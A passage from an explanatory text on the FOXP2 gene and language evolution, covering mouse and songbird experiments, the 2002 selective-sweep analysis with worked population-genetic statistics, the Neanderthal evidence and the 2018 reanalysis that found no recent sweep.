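The gene is active in some parts of the brain and inactive in others. Reimers-Kipping, Hevers and colleagues (2011), in *Humanized Foxp2 Specifically Affects Cortico-Basal Ganglia Circuits*, counted the neurons that contained its protein in adult and young mice. (Geneticists write the mouse gene as Foxp2 and the bird gene as FoxP2.) The protein was present in 91 per cent of neurons in the upper part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps turn repeated actions into habits. It was also present in 94 per cent of neurons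 in one part of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and in 71 per cent of the large output cells of the cerebellum, which helps to time movements. In the motor cortex, 66 per cent of neurons in the deepest layer contained the protein, and none did in the upper layers examined.

Brain scans of the KE family fit this pattern fairly well. The affected members' brains look normal at first sight, but careful measurement shows slight differences in the striatum, the cerebellum and the inferior frontal gyrus, a region of the cortex long associated with speech.

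### The two human changes

The human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee's at two positions, and the KE mutation is at neither of them. Accounts that confuse these differences with the KE mutation make the gene look much more like a switch for language than it is.

| Position | Change | Part of the protein | Who carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 303 | Threonine to asparagine | Outside the forkhead domain | All living people, as far as anyone knows |
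| 325 | Asparagine to serine | Outside the forkhead domain | All living people, with extremely rare exceptions |
| 553 (KE mutation) | Arginine to histidine | Inside the forkhead domain | Affected members of the KE family, in one copy |

Researchers took an interest in the two human changes to the FOXP2 protein because the protein evolves so slowly. The chimpanzee and mouse versions differ at only one amino acid, although the two lineages separated many times longer ago than those of humans and chimpanzees. Neanderthals had the same two changes as humans. When and why the changes spread is a separate question from what the gene does.

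Formenti, Absolon and colleagues (2026), in *The Vertebrate Genomes Project Phase I*, compared the gene across nearly 580 species, using far more complete genomes than earlier researchers had. They found the human amino acid at position 303 in most ray-finned fishes, the group that includes nearly all familiar fish, though not in salmon and their close relatives. They also found it in one lizard, the blue-tongued skink, but in no other mammal in the sample. For years the change had seemed to exist in no other animal, and Bornschein, Zeberg and colleagues (2023) still described it that way in *Functional dissection of two amino acid substitutions unique to the human FOXP2*.

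The human amino acid at position 325 is more widespread among mammals. Formenti and colleagues found it in every carnivoran they sampled, the order that includes cats, dogs and seals, and in some bats, including all those sampled from one of the two main branches of the bat family tree. They also found it in three amphibians and three ray-finned fishes.

Neither amino acid change is enough by itself to make an animal talk. Animals can also learn sounds without either change, since the review *FOXP2* (2013) notes that whales, which learn their calls, have neither. As Formenti and colleagues point out, only humans have both, but this is weak evidence that the combination matters, because when two changes are each uncommon, a species with both will often be the only one. The fish are also an imperfect comparison, because the protein sequence around the two positions has changed a good deal in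 ray-finned fishes but hardly varies in other vertebrates, and the same amino acid may behave differently in a different sequence.

### Mice with the KE mutation

For *Impaired Synaptic Plasticity and Motor Learning in Mice with a Point Mutation* (2008), Groszer, Keays and colleagues bred mice with the KE mutation in one copy of the gene, as in the family. The mice were healthy and their brains looked normal. The team put tilted running wheels in their cages and recorded how they ran. On the first day they did as well as their ordinary littermates. Over the following days, the ordinary mice quickly learned to run faster and for longer at a stretch. The mutants improved more slowly, although the length of their runs eventually caught up. A second group had to balance on a rotating rod that gradually sped up, and the result was much the same.

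The mutants spent as much time on the wheels as the others, showed no extra anxiety, and showed no general learning problem in a maze. They could make the movements but were slow to get better at them.

The team then looked for a cause in slices of the striatum. After a burst of strong stimulation, the connections between neurons there normally stay weaker for a long time. This weakening, called long-term depression, is one of the ways experience alters the brain. In slices from the mutants, the connections weakened only briefly.

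The calls of mouse pups were less informative about the human disorder. Pups that stray from the nest call in ultrasound, and those with one mutated copy of Foxp2 called as often as ordinary pups. Pups with two mutated copies didn't call when they were alone. They did produce complex ultrasonic calls when someone lifted them into the air, and they were very sick, so Groszer and colleagues suspected that they were too weak to call much. Later work on adult mice found a closer parallel. Chabout and colleagues (2016) reported in *A Foxp2 Mutation Implicated in Human Speech Deficits Alters Sequencing* that the KE mutation changed how adult males strung their calls together.

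Kurt, Fisher and Ehret (2012), in *Foxp2 Mutations Impair Auditory-Motor Association Learning*, tested how well mice learn to link sounds to actions, an ability that talking requires. They trained the mice in a two-compartment box to avoid an unpleasant stimulus by moving in response to sounds. Mice with either of two mutations found in human families were markedly slow to learn.

These experiments can't reveal anything about grammar, and mouse calls are largely innate, so even the results on calling have limited relevance to speech. But the experiments are good evidence that the gene helped mammals learn movements long before there were people, and that speech uses this older system.

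### Mice with the human version

In 2009 Enard, Gehre and colleagues in Pääbo's laboratory altered the mouse gene so that its protein had the human amino acids at both positions (*A Humanized Version of Foxp2 Affects Cortico-Basal Ganglia Circuits in Mice*). An ordinary mouse is a reasonable stand-in for our distant ancestors in this experiment because its protein is so close to the chimpanzee's.

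The team took almost 300 measurements of the animals' bodies and behaviour, and most were normal. The altered mice explored less and had lower levels of dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal. Neurons in their striatum had longer branches and showed stronger long-term depression. Reimers-Kipping and colleagues later found longer branches in the cortex and thalamus as well, but not in the amygdala or the cerebellum. Their recordings of long-term depression came from only seven neurons in each group.

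Altering the Foxp2 gene in mice did not give them speech, and Language Log's *Mice with the "language gene" stay mum* used this result to illustrate the limits of looking for a gene "for" any ability. *Ultrasonic vocalizations in mouse models for speech and socio-cognitive disorders* (Fischer and Hammerschmidt, 2011) reports that the altered pups made as many calls as ordinary pups, of the same length and types, and that their calls otherwise differed only slightly.

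The human version of FOXP2 strengthened long-term depression in the striatum, while the KE mutation abolished it. Fisher (2016), in *Evolution of language*, takes this as a sign that the experiment detected an effect of the human changes themselves, since a change that merely disrupted the gene should have had the same effect as the KE mutation. Estruch and colleagues (2016), in *Functional characterization of rare FOXP2 variants in neurodevelopmental disorder*, suggest that the human changes may have spread because they enhanced the protein. That is possible, but a stronger response in a slice of mouse brain is not necessarily an improvement for mice, let alone for humans.

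Schreiweis and colleagues (2014), in *Humanized Foxp2 accelerates learning by enhancing transitions from declarative to procedural performance*, tested whether the human version of the gene affects how mice learn. The mice ran down a T-shaped maze and turned left or right for food. The correct turn depended on the texture of the floor (McGovern Institute, *McGovern neuroscientists identify key role of language gene*, 2014). Animals first solve such a task with declarative memory, which stores places and events. With practice, the turn becomes a habit, stored in procedural memory. Mice with the human version learned faster than ordinary mice when declarative and procedural learning could interfere with each other.

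The researchers suggest that a similar change helped our ancestors to acquire speech. The idea is reasonable, because a child learning to talk has to turn deliberate attempts at sounds into automatic routines, but other skills, such as tying shoelaces, are learned the same way. Brembs (2014), in *Humanized FoxP2 and the timing of habits*, adds an important limitation. Mouse DNA controlled the production of the human protein, so the mice presumably made it at the times and places that a mouse normally would. He thought it remarkable that they differed from other mice at all.

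Bornschein and colleagues later separated the two changes by breeding one line of mice with each. In eight recordings from striatal neurons with only the change at 303, long-term depression was about as strong as in mice with both changes. Twelve recordings from neurons with only the change at 325 showed no detectable difference from ordinary mice. Both samples are small, and a change with no effect on this one measure may still have other effects. If the result holds, the mouse striatum was altered by the change at 303, which most ray-finned fishes share.

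### Songbirds with less FoxP2

Young male zebra finches learn to sing by listening to an adult and practising until they match him, which is much closer to how children learn to talk than anything mice do. The birds use a part of the striatum called Area X for this learning, and FoxP2 activity there appears to rise during periods of vocal learning.

In 2007 Sebastian Haesler and colleagues injected a virus into Area X, a brain region, of young male zebra finches to reduce the amount of FoxP2. When the birds copied their tutors' songs, they left out some syllables, got others wrong, and varied more from one performance to the next. In 2021 Lei Xiao and colleagues reduced FoxP2 in adult finches that had already learned their songs. The birds began to repeat syllables, and their singing recovered when the researchers restored the gene's activity. So birds still need the gene to sing normally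 after their song circuits have developed and they have learned the song.

The bird experiments are the best evidence that FoxP2 helps animals learn and produce sequences of sound. Zebra finches are excellent mimics even though they lack the human amino acid at position 303, which is a reason to avoid attributing too much to the human version. Birdsong has no known nesting, so we can learn little about Merge from these experiments.

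### Needed for speech, or the origin of speech

Damage to FOXP2 takes away normal speech, but this doesn't show that a change in the gene created speech. A gene can be necessary for a trait without being its origin. Mice with two broken copies of FOXP2 die young, for example, which shows that they need the gene to survive but not that a change in it first made survival possible.

The KE mutation damages a part of the protein that we share with other vertebrates. The affected relatives still have both of the changes that distinguish the human protein from the chimpanzee one, so their difficulties show that human speech depends on the gene's ancient function. To find out what the human changes added, we would need to study someone without them, but Bornschein and colleagues found nobody with the older amino acid at either position in a database of 125,642 people.

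FOXP2 is one of many genes that speech depends on. Fisher describes three recent studies that sequenced the DNA of children with apraxia of speech. The studies found a probable genetic cause in between 21 and 32 per cent of the children, and the genes that came up repeatedly were others, such as SETBP1 and DDX3X. If disrupting speech were enough to show that a gene had created it, the evidence for each of these genes would be as good as the evidence for FOXP2. The affected members of the KE family also speak in sentences, though with difficulty. This suggests that the damage leaves much of language intact, but they still have one good copy of the gene, and nobody knows what a person with none would be able to do.

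Ordinary differences in language skill have not been traced to FOXP2 either. Early studies tested common variants in a few favourite genes in small groups of people, and many of their results have not held up in larger samples. Fisher describes a study of five reading and language skills in up to 34,000 people. It found only one place in the genome with a clear effect, which was on word reading, and the nearby genes were three others, not FOXP2. It found none for repeating made-up words, the task that the KE family finds so difficult. A much larger study compared about 52,000 people who said they had a diagnosis of dyslexia with more than a million who did not. It found 42 places linked to dyslexia, and these included none of the common variants that earlier small studies had linked to reading or language.

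Studies of this kind compare people who have different alleles. Practically everyone alive has the same amino acids at positions 303 and 325 of the FOXP2 protein, so these studies could not detect the effect of the two human changes, however large it was. Their findings therefore count less against a past role for FOXP2 than they may seem to.

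## The FOXP2 sweep: the 2002 evidence and the 2018 reanalysis

Geneticists can try to estimate when the two human changes in the FOXP2 protein spread by studying the DNA on either side, even though they can't compare people with and without the changes. In 2002 this method seemed to show that a version of FOXP2 had swept through our species within the last 200,000 years, which gave the late-mutation hypothesis a specific gene and an approximate date.

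The result came from Enard and colleagues (2002), in *Molecular evolution of FOXP2, a gene involved in speech and language*. They first examined the protein, which had changed only once in the roughly 130 million years of evolution that separate mice from the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, but twice in about five million years on the human line. The team calculated that this difference was very unlikely if the protein had evolved at a constant rate (p < 0.001). Selection may have favoured the two human changes, or the protein may have become freer to vary, which the team couldn't exclude. Either way, the changes could have happened at any time since the split from chimpanzees. To estimate when, the team studied genetic variation among living people.

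### How a sweep distorts nearby variation

The coding part of a gene is split into exons, separated by introns, which the cell cuts out before it makes the protein. Both human changes are in exon 7 of FOXP2. Enard's team sequenced 14,063 letters of DNA from the three introns just before that exon in 20 people: seven from Africa, five from mainland Asia, four from Europe, three from Australia and Papua New Guinea, and one from South America. Each person has two copies of chromosome 7, so the sample contained 40 copies.

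A recent sweep should leave an excess of rare variants in such a sample, because nearly all the mutations that have appeared since are still rare.

A sweep should also leave some ancestral alleles unexpectedly rare. If the favoured mutation arises on a chromosome with a derived allele at a nearby site, where most chromosomes have the ancestral one, the derived allele spreads with the mutation. Occasionally two chromosomes exchange segments between the two sites, which puts the favoured mutation next to an ancestral allele and keeps that allele from disappearing. At the end of the sweep, nearly everyone has the derived allele and a few people have the ancestral one. This is unusual because most derived alleles never become common.

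### Tajima's D and Fay and Wu's H

Tajima's D detects an excess of rare variants by comparing two estimates of diversity. One is based on the number of variable sites, *S*. Larger samples contain more variable sites, so the formula divides *S* by a correction, *a*₁ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of chromosomes. This gives the number of differences we would expect between two chromosomes picked at random from a population of constant size with random mating and no selection. The other estimate, π, is the average number of differences actually observed between pairs. Then:

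D = (π − *S*/*a*₁) / (expected standard deviation of that difference)

A rare variant adds as much to *S* as a common one, but it adds little to π because few pairs of chromosomes differ at that site. An excess of rare variants therefore makes *D* negative.

Enard's team found 47 variable sites. For 40 chromosomes *a*₁ is 4.25, so the expected number of differences is 47/4.25, or about 11. The observed average was about 4.2. The numerator is therefore about −6.8, and dividing it by the standard deviation of about 3.1 gives D = −2.20. At 31 of the 47 sites, a single chromosome differed from the other 39.

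Under the simple model, chance would produce a value this low about twice in 1,000 samples. Population growth also creates rare variants, but throughout the genome. The team therefore compared FOXP2 with 313 other genes already sequenced in a different sample of 164 chromosomes, and found only one with a lower D.

Fay and Wu's H detects derived alleles that have become very common. To calculate it, geneticists have to know which allele at each site is ancestral, and Enard's team used chimpanzee and orang-utan DNA to find out. H is π minus another estimate of diversity, θ_H, which weights each site in proportion to the square of the number of chromosomes with the derived allele. Forty chromosomes make 780 pairs. A site where 39 of them have the derived allele adds 39/780, or 0.05, to π and 39²/780, or 1.95, to θ_H, so it lowers H by 1.9. A site where only one chromosome has the derived allele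 hardly affects θ_H.

In the 2002 sample θ_H was about 16.5, which made H = −12.24. The simple model would produce an H that low about 4 per cent of the time. Enard and colleagues accepted that combining people from different continents might have helped make D negative, but thought it very unlikely to make H significantly negative. They concluded that a sweep was the best explanation for the two results together.

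The H result depended heavily on one person. In 2009 Ptak, Enard and colleagues reported in *Linkage Disequilibrium Extends Across Putative Selected Sites in FOXP2* that 16 of the rare alleles came from a single Nigerian, and that seven of these were ancestral. If each of the seven was on only one of the 40 chromosomes, together they lowered H by about 13, more than enough to account for its negative value. If the same is true of all 16, they also account for about two-fifths of the negative numerator of D.

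### How Enard's team dated the sweep

To estimate when the sweep had ended, the team simulated many sweeps with different times since fixation and checked how often the simulated variation matched the real data. They assumed a randomly mating population with a constant effective size of 10,000, and a new mutation that was beneficial from the start. They tried selection coefficients of 5, 1 and 0.5 per cent and used 1 per cent, which fitted best.

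The best estimate for the time since fixation was zero. After a sweep, the rare ancestral alleles soon disappear by chance, so a sample that contains several of them fits a very recent sweep best. The 95 per cent range ran from zero to 6,000 generations, or 120,000 years at 20 years per generation. Pääbo gave the New York Times this upper limit of 120,000 years. With more realistic generations of 25 to 30 years, the limit would be 150,000 to 180,000 years.

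Enard and colleagues concluded that fixation had occurred within the last 200,000 years. This figure includes a margin they added because population growth could have preserved the rare alleles for longer. They said the date was compatible with the idea that better speech had driven the expansion of modern humans, but they presented the link between the two amino acids and speech as speculation.

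The date is for the end of the sweep, not the mutation's origin. With a 1 per cent selective advantage, a mutation that reached fixation 50,000 years ago would have arisen about 100,000 years ago or earlier. So even if the 2002 result had been right, it would have fitted a slow spread that began long before Klein's cultural revolution at least as well as it fitted a mutation that set off the revolution.

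### The Neanderthal discovery

If the two changes had spread only among modern humans within the last 200,000 years, Neanderthals should have lacked them. Krause, Lalueza-Fox and colleagues (2007), in *The Derived FOXP2 Variant of Modern Humans Was Shared with Neandertals*, found both changes in two Neanderthal males from El Sidrón, a cave in northern Spain.

Contamination was the main worry, because anyone who handles a bone can leave DNA on it, and most modern human DNA looks the same as Neanderthal DNA. The excavators had removed the bones under sterile conditions and frozen them at once. Krause's team tested 46 extracts from 22 Neanderthal bones and chose two bones in which about 98 to 99 per cent of the human-like mitochondrial DNA was of the Neanderthal type. They also checked places on other chromosomes where they expected Neanderthals to differ from living people. All 15 results from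 the Y chromosome, for example, showed ancestral alleles that nearly all living men lack.

The team recovered the DNA for position 303 of the protein six times and for position 325 three times, and got the human version every time. Laboratories in Barcelona and Lyon repeated the work on one of the two individuals and got the same result.

Krause and colleagues also examined the surrounding DNA. They obtained results from both Neanderthals at seven of the sites where Enard's team had found very common derived alleles. Both Neanderthals had the derived allele at six of these sites, and at the seventh one result was derived and the other ancestral. So these Neanderthals had most of the haplotype that had supposedly swept through modern humans after the two lines separated.

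Krause and colleagues thought that the sweep had probably begun before Neanderthals and modern humans split, which they put at 400,000 to 300,000 years ago. They reasoned that Enard's method allowed fixation as early as 260,000 years ago, if humans and chimpanzees had separated 6.5 million years ago. A sweep with a 1 per cent advantage takes 50,000 to 80,000 years by their reckoning, so this one could have started up to 340,000 years ago, just early enough for their split dates. That is much too late for the split dates researchers use now, the most recent of which is about 550,000 years ago.

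### Coop's objection

Coop, Bullaughey and colleagues (2008) argued in *The Timing of Selection at the Human FOXP2 Gene* that the variation in living people was unlikely if the sweep was that old. One of them, Molly Przeworski, had also worked on the 2002 paper. Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018) summarise the objection in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*: the rare ancestral alleles would have had to survive at low frequency for more than 300,000 years.

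That would be a long time for a rare allele to last. In an idealised population of 10,000, an allele carried by one chromosome in 40 takes on average about 3,800 generations, or roughly 100,000 years, to disappear, if it disappears at all. Some alleles last much longer, but a group of rare alleles is better evidence for a recent sweep than for one that ended hundreds of thousands of years ago.

Coop's team also dated the sweep by a separate method. A sweep leaves most people with copies of a single haplotype, so the mutations that have since accumulated on those copies can be used to estimate when it happened. Ptak and colleagues considered this method more reliable than Enard's because it needed fewer assumptions about population history. They cite the resulting date as 42,000 years ago. A later paper, which Hawks quotes in *The FoxP2 protein sequence from Neandertals and Denisovans is shared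 by many*, cites it as 55,000 years ago. Both dates are close to Klein's, so the early separation of the San is as much a problem for them as for the mutation he proposed.

Coop and colleagues suggested that a little interbreeding might explain why Neanderthals had the two changes, and that further experiments might be needed to rule out contamination. Nobody had found evidence of interbreeding by 2008, so it looked unlikely then, but geneticists now know that it occurred more than once. However, later ancient genomes showed that both Neanderthals and Denisovans had the changes. If the changes had arisen in *Homo sapiens* after the split, interbreeding would have had to carry them into both groups. It is simpler to suppose that the common ancestor of all three already had them. Science News' *The 'language gene' didn't give humans a big leg up in evolution* puts the changes at least 700,000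 years ago on that reasoning, although some estimates of the split are later.

### Whether the sweep was for the two amino acids

The Neanderthal evidence suggested that the two amino-acid changes were old, while the variation in living people suggested that the sweep was recent. Both could be right if selection had favoured something other than those changes. Ptak's team, which included Enard, Krause and Pääbo, looked for a way to test this.

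They returned to the Nigerian with the seven rare ancestral alleles. If selection had acted on exon 7, those alleles had survived because two chromosomes had exchanged segments at a point between the alleles and the exon. That exchange would have affected only the alleles' side of the exon. On the other side, this person should have had the same DNA as almost everyone else, because rare alleles could survive there only through a separate exchange.

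Ptak and colleagues sequenced 7,606 letters on the far side of exon 7 and found five more ancestral alleles that were absent from the human reference genome and from the three other people they sequenced. They then tested 14 more Nigerians at sites on both sides of the exon and found two main haplotypes. One had the derived alleles at all six sites, two before the exon and four after it, and the other had the ancestral alleles at all six. In simulations, a sweep centred on exon 7 almost never produced such a perfect association across the exon (p ≤ 0.001).

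They considered five explanations:

- There had been no sweep, and the signal was false.
- The sweep had begun before the split from Neanderthals.
- The changes were recent, and Neanderthals seemed to have them because of interbreeding or contamination.
- The changes were old but had remained uncommon, and had spread to two haplotypes before selection favoured them.
- The changes were old, and a later sweep had favoured some other variant in or near FOXP2.

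They favoured the last explanation, which kept the recent sweep but no longer tied it to the only two changes anyone had studied. They considered a false signal unlikely but possible. They also found that the ancestral alleles, which had seemed rare in a worldwide sample of 20 people, belonged to one of the two main haplotypes among Nigerians, and this now looks like an early sign that the signal was false.

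In 2013 Tomislav Maricic and colleagues proposed a new target for the sweep. They compared Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA with that of 50 living people and found a difference in intron 9 that nearly all of the 50 shared. It lies at a site where the protein POU3F2 attaches to the DNA and may influence how much FOXP2 the cell makes. In laboratory cells, POU3F2 attached less efficiently to the newer version of the site than to the ancestral one. The difference could plausibly have changed the gene's regulation, so FOXP2 could still have contributed to a late change in language even though Neanderthals had the same FOXP2 protein.

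### The 2018 reanalysis

Sixteen years after the original paper, Atkinson's team repeated its tests with much more data. They used 53 genomes from the Human Genome Diversity Panel, a collection of DNA from populations around the world, and a second set from the 1000 Genomes Project. Both sets covered the entire gene. For each group of people, the team also calculated D for stretches of the same length, about 773,000 letters, across the rest of the genome. They counted D at FOXP2 as significant if it was among the lowest 5 per cent of that group's values.

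When the team analyzed all 53 people together, about three-quarters of them non-African, D was −1.305 and significant. This reproduced the 2002 result with a roughly similar mix of people, since 13 of the original 20 were non-African. When they tested the two groups separately, D was −0.573 for Africans and about −0.66 for non-Africans, and neither value was significant. The 1000 Genomes data showed the same pattern for the whole gene.

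The table also includes D for the three introns that Enard's team had sequenced. An asterisk marks the values that Atkinson and colleagues found significantly low.

| People tested | Whole gene, Diversity Panel | Whole gene, 1000 Genomes | Three introns, Diversity Panel | Three introns, 1000 Genomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | −1.305* | −1.819* | −1.858 | −2.152 |
| Africans | −0.573 | −1.110 | −1.229 | −1.180 |
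| Non-Africans | −0.657 | −1.450 | −1.279 | −2.215* |

All these values are negative, but so are the averages for the rest of the genome. In the 1000 Genomes data, for example, the average for non-Africans was −1.193, so −1.450 looks much less remarkable than it would if the average were zero.

The results for H were similar. In the Diversity Panel, H was −2.993 overall, −0.571 for non-Africans and +5.983 for Africans. None of these values was significant. A sweep shared by all living people should have left some trace in Africans too, but their H was positive.

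Natural selection removes harmful mutations from important sequences, which can also lower D. To account for this, Atkinson and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3,166 genes that have a similar proportion of coding DNA to FOXP2. They still found no sign of a sweep when they tested Africans and non-Africans separately.

### How a few Africans can produce a false signal

People outside Africa descend mainly from a small group that left the continent, so they carry only part of Africa's genetic diversity. Two non-Africans chosen at random therefore tend to differ at fewer sites than two Africans. As the population outside Africa later grew, it gained many new mutations, most of them still rare. This history alone makes D somewhat negative across the genome.

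Adding a few Africans to a mostly non-African sample makes D even more negative. Suppose 18 chromosomes from outside Africa vary at seven sites, and any two differ at an average of two sites. For 18 chromosomes, *a*₁ is 3.44, so the expected number of differences is 7/3.44, or about two. D is close to zero because the observed and expected numbers are nearly equal.

Adding both chromosomes of one African, who has ten variants that are absent from the other 18 chromosomes, brings the sample to 20 chromosomes and 17 variable sites. Each of the ten variants is on only one of this person's two chromosomes, and at the original seven sites the person is much like everyone else. For 20 chromosomes *a*₁ is 3.55, so the expected number of differences rises from two to 17/3.55, or 4.8.

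The observed average rises much less. A variant on one chromosome out of 20 makes a difference only in the 19 of 190 possible pairs that include that chromosome. Each new variant therefore adds 0.1 to the average, and all ten add 1. The observed average rises from two to three while the expected number rises from two to 4.8, and D falls from about zero to about −1.4 without any selection.

The ten variants may be old and common in Africa, but each appears only once in this sample, so the formula counts it as a recent mutation. A larger African sample would contain several copies of the common ones, and the two estimates would be closer together. H can be skewed in the same way, because an ancestral allele that is common in part of Africa looks very rare in a sample with only one or two people from there. The 2002 sample had seven Africans, but the Nigerian with 16 of the rare alleles affected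 it much as the newcomer does in this example.

This explains why a mixed sample can have a low D, but it doesn't fully explain why FOXP2 stood out. Atkinson's team compared D at FOXP2 with averages from elsewhere in the genome for the same mixed sample, where combining Africans and non-Africans also lowers D. FOXP2 was still in the lowest 5 per cent. One possible reason is that FOXP2 has at least one major group of haplotypes found only in Africa, so adding Africans to the sample may introduce more new variants there than at most genes. The result could also be chance, since one stretch in 20 falls in the lowest 5 per cent.

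### The regulatory site and the family of haplotypes

Atkinson and colleagues found that the ancestral allele at Maricic's regulatory site was still common in parts of Africa. It made up 43 per cent of copies in a sample of the ‡Khomani San of South Africa, 17 per cent among San from Namibia and about 7 per cent among the Luhya of Kenya. Maricic's panel of 50 people evidently included too few from those parts of Africa to show this.

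The 43 per cent figure comes from only seven people (six copies out of 14), so the true frequency of the ancestral allele could be anywhere from about 18 to 71 per cent, but the argument hardly depends on the exact number. If modern language required the derived allele, people without it would have obvious difficulties. At a frequency of 43 per cent, nearly one person in five would be expected to have two ancestral copies. Yet Atkinson and colleagues point out that no population is known to differ from others in its capacity for language. The derived allele might still have a slight effect, but it can't be what made language possible.

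In a stretch of 2,251 letters of DNA around this site, the team found several positions that hardly vary between other mammals but do vary between people. Sequences that stay the same for millions of years usually do something important, so the team suggests that this stretch once helped control FOXP2 and has lost some of its function in humans. They detected slight activity there in human brain tissue, but couldn't tell whether it was a separate signal or part of the intron that the cell had not yet cut out. People with different versions of the stretch can all talk.

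The team also drew networks of haplotypes, in which each point is a haplotype and the length of a line between two points represents the number of mutations separating them. A recent sweep should produce a star, with one very common haplotype in the middle and many rare ones a short distance away. The networks did have a common haplotype that occurred in every population, but several very different ones appeared among the San, the Mbuti of central Africa and a few other groups. Most non-Africans clustered together, as expected if their ancestors left Africa with only some of the haplotypes found there.

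The team estimated how long ago the copies of FOXP2 in seven African genomes last shared an ancestor. They were looking for signs that selection had preserved several old versions of the gene, and found none. The estimate for FOXP2 did not differ significantly from those for the two comparison regions. This also counts somewhat against a recent sweep, which should have made the common ancestor unusually recent.

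### What the reanalysis leaves open

Some of Atkinson's results are harder to explain by mixing populations. In the 1000 Genomes data, the three introns that Enard's team sequenced have a D of −2.215 among non-Africans alone, which is significant and almost identical to the original −2.20. The value for Africans and non-Africans together is slightly less extreme and not significant, so adding Africans can't have caused this signal.

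The result may still be a false positive. The table has eight results for Africans or non-Africans alone. If these were independent tests and there had been no selection, the chance of at least one falling in the lowest 5 per cent would be about one in three. D also varied greatly between neighbouring parts of FOXP2 when the team divided the gene into segments of 1,500 or 6,000 letters. The same three introns gave no significant result among the non-Africans in the Diversity Panel.

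Even a real sweep outside Africa would give the late-mutation hypothesis little support. A sweep that happened after people left the continent can't explain why Africans also have language. An earlier sweep that affected everyone should also be visible in Africans, but their D for these introns is not significant in either dataset.

The tests are also poor at detecting old sweeps. For an allele with a 1 per cent advantage, D works best on sweeps about 50,000 years old and H on slightly older ones, but both have lost much of their power by about 90,000 years. The reanalysis is therefore stronger evidence against a sweep at Klein's date than against one 150,000 years ago. But Enard's team had used the same two statistics, so if the sweep was too old for the tests to detect, the 2002 signal was not evidence for it.

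Atkinson and colleagues looked for older selection with the McDonald–Kreitman test, which compares differences between species with variation within them. In DNA that codes for proteins, some mutations change an amino acid and others are silent. If selection has favoured amino-acid changes, they should make up a larger share of the fixed differences between two species than of the variation within each, because favoured mutations spread through a species quickly and so spend little time as variants.

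Atkinson and colleagues compared the FOXP2 coding sequence in humans and ten chimpanzees. They found two amino-acid changes and 11 silent changes among the fixed differences, and six amino-acid changes and 16 silent changes among the variants. The usual estimate of the proportion of amino-acid differences that selection drove to fixation is 1 − (11 × 6)/(2 × 16), or −1.06. They write that a negative value generally suggests positive selection, but with this formula it points away from positive selection, because amino-acid changes are less common among the fixed differences than among the variants. With so few changes, the test couldn't show much either way, and the result was far from significant (p = 0.68).

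An old sweep for the two amino acids therefore remains possible. The protein changed unusually fast on the human line, and the 2018 paper removed only the evidence that the change was recent.

### No recent sweep does not mean no role in language

Fisher, who co-authored the 2002 paper, accepted in *Human genetics* (2019) that the new analyses overturned its conclusion about recent selection. Krause, who had found the two changes in Neanderthals, told Science News that FOXP2 was "not the one gene to rule them all". In Nature News' *Diverse genome study upends understanding of how language evolved* (2018), Atkinson said the situation was much more complicated than the "very clean story" in textbooks.

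None of this weakens the evidence from families, mice and birds that FOXP2 matters for speech, because that evidence doesn't depend on when any version of the gene spread. Atkinson and colleagues explicitly say they don't dispute it. The two human amino acids could have helped our ancestors control sequences of sounds, perhaps 700,000 years ago or more, and later changes in other genes could have built on that ability. This history would fit an early origin of speech, like the one Dediu and Levinson propose, much better than a late one.

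The lack of a detectable sweep would not prove that selection had played no part within the last 200,000 years. Selection on an allele that is already fairly common leaves a much weaker trace than selection on a new mutation, because the common allele already sits on several haplotypes. But this possibility does little to support the idea that one new mutation abruptly changed human life, since such a mutation should have produced the strong, simple pattern that Enard's team thought they had found.

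The late-mutation hypothesis could still involve FOXP2 if another regulatory change arose in the gene after the split from Neanderthals. Within the 2,251 letters around Maricic's site, Atkinson's team found no difference that separates all the living people they studied from all three ancient genomes they used, two Neanderthal and one Denisovan. But the whole gene is more than 600,000 letters long, and a change elsewhere in it could have affected where or when the brain makes the protein. For such a change to replace the two amino acid changes in the hypothesis, all living people, including the San, would have to share it, and Neanderthals would have to lack it.

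## Genome-wide searches for a late change shared by all living people

FOXP2 is one of about 20,000 human genes, and a late mutation could have happened in any of the others or in the DNA that controls them. Geneticists can search for it without guessing which gene changed, because the late-mutation hypothesis predicts that all or nearly all living people have the derived allele, while Neanderthals and Denisovans have the ancestral one. If the allele spread in a selective sweep, everyone's copies of the DNA around it should also trace back to a single recent ancestor.

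### Population splits as a limit

The allele must also have had time and opportunity to reach everyone. In *The Simons Genome Diversity Project*, Mallick, Li and colleagues (2016) sequenced the genomes of 300 people from 142 populations, partly to date when those populations separated. They estimated how long ago chromosomes from two populations last shared an ancestor at each point in the genome. They dated the separation to the time by which half of the two populations' lineages came from the same ancestral population. In *Insights into human genetic variation and population history from 929 diverse genomes*, Bergström, McCarthy and colleagues (2020) made similar estimates with better information about which variants lie on the same chromosome.

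| Populations | Mallick and colleagues: midpoint and range, years ago | Bergström and colleagues: midpoint, years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Khoe-San and non-Africans | 131,000 (173,000 to 82,000) | 162,000 |
| Mbuti of central Africa and non-Africans | 112,000 (171,000 to 67,000) | 123,000 |
| Khoe-San and Yoruba of west Africa | 87,000 (120,000 to 58,000) | 126,000 |
| Mbuti and Yoruba | 56,000 (85,000 to 32,000) | 69,000 |

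The ranges run from the time by which 75 per cent of lineages had a common source to the time by which 25 per cent did, so they reflect how slowly the populations separated, not the margin of error. The uncertainty is larger than these ranges, because the mutation rate could be 30 per cent higher or lower than the one Mallick and colleagues used.

Bergström and colleagues compared their African results with simulations of sudden splits, and none of the results matched. They found signs of gene flow between the San and the Biaka of central Africa until at least 50,000 years ago, and among the Biaka, Mbuti and Yoruba until much more recently. They concluded that a single date doesn't adequately describe how early populations separated.

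This gene flow could have spread a mutation that arose 50,000 years ago to everyone. Suppose that an allele with a 1 per cent advantage is already universal in one population, and that one person per generation moves to another population and has children there. Each newcomer brings two copies, and each copy has about a 1 per cent chance of escaping early loss, so one copy should take hold within about 50 generations, or 1,500 years.

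An allele with a 1 per cent advantage would need some 50,000 years to spread through even one population, so a mutation that arose at Klein's date would barely have finished spreading by now. To reach every population in about 10,000 years, it would need an advantage of well over 5 per cent.

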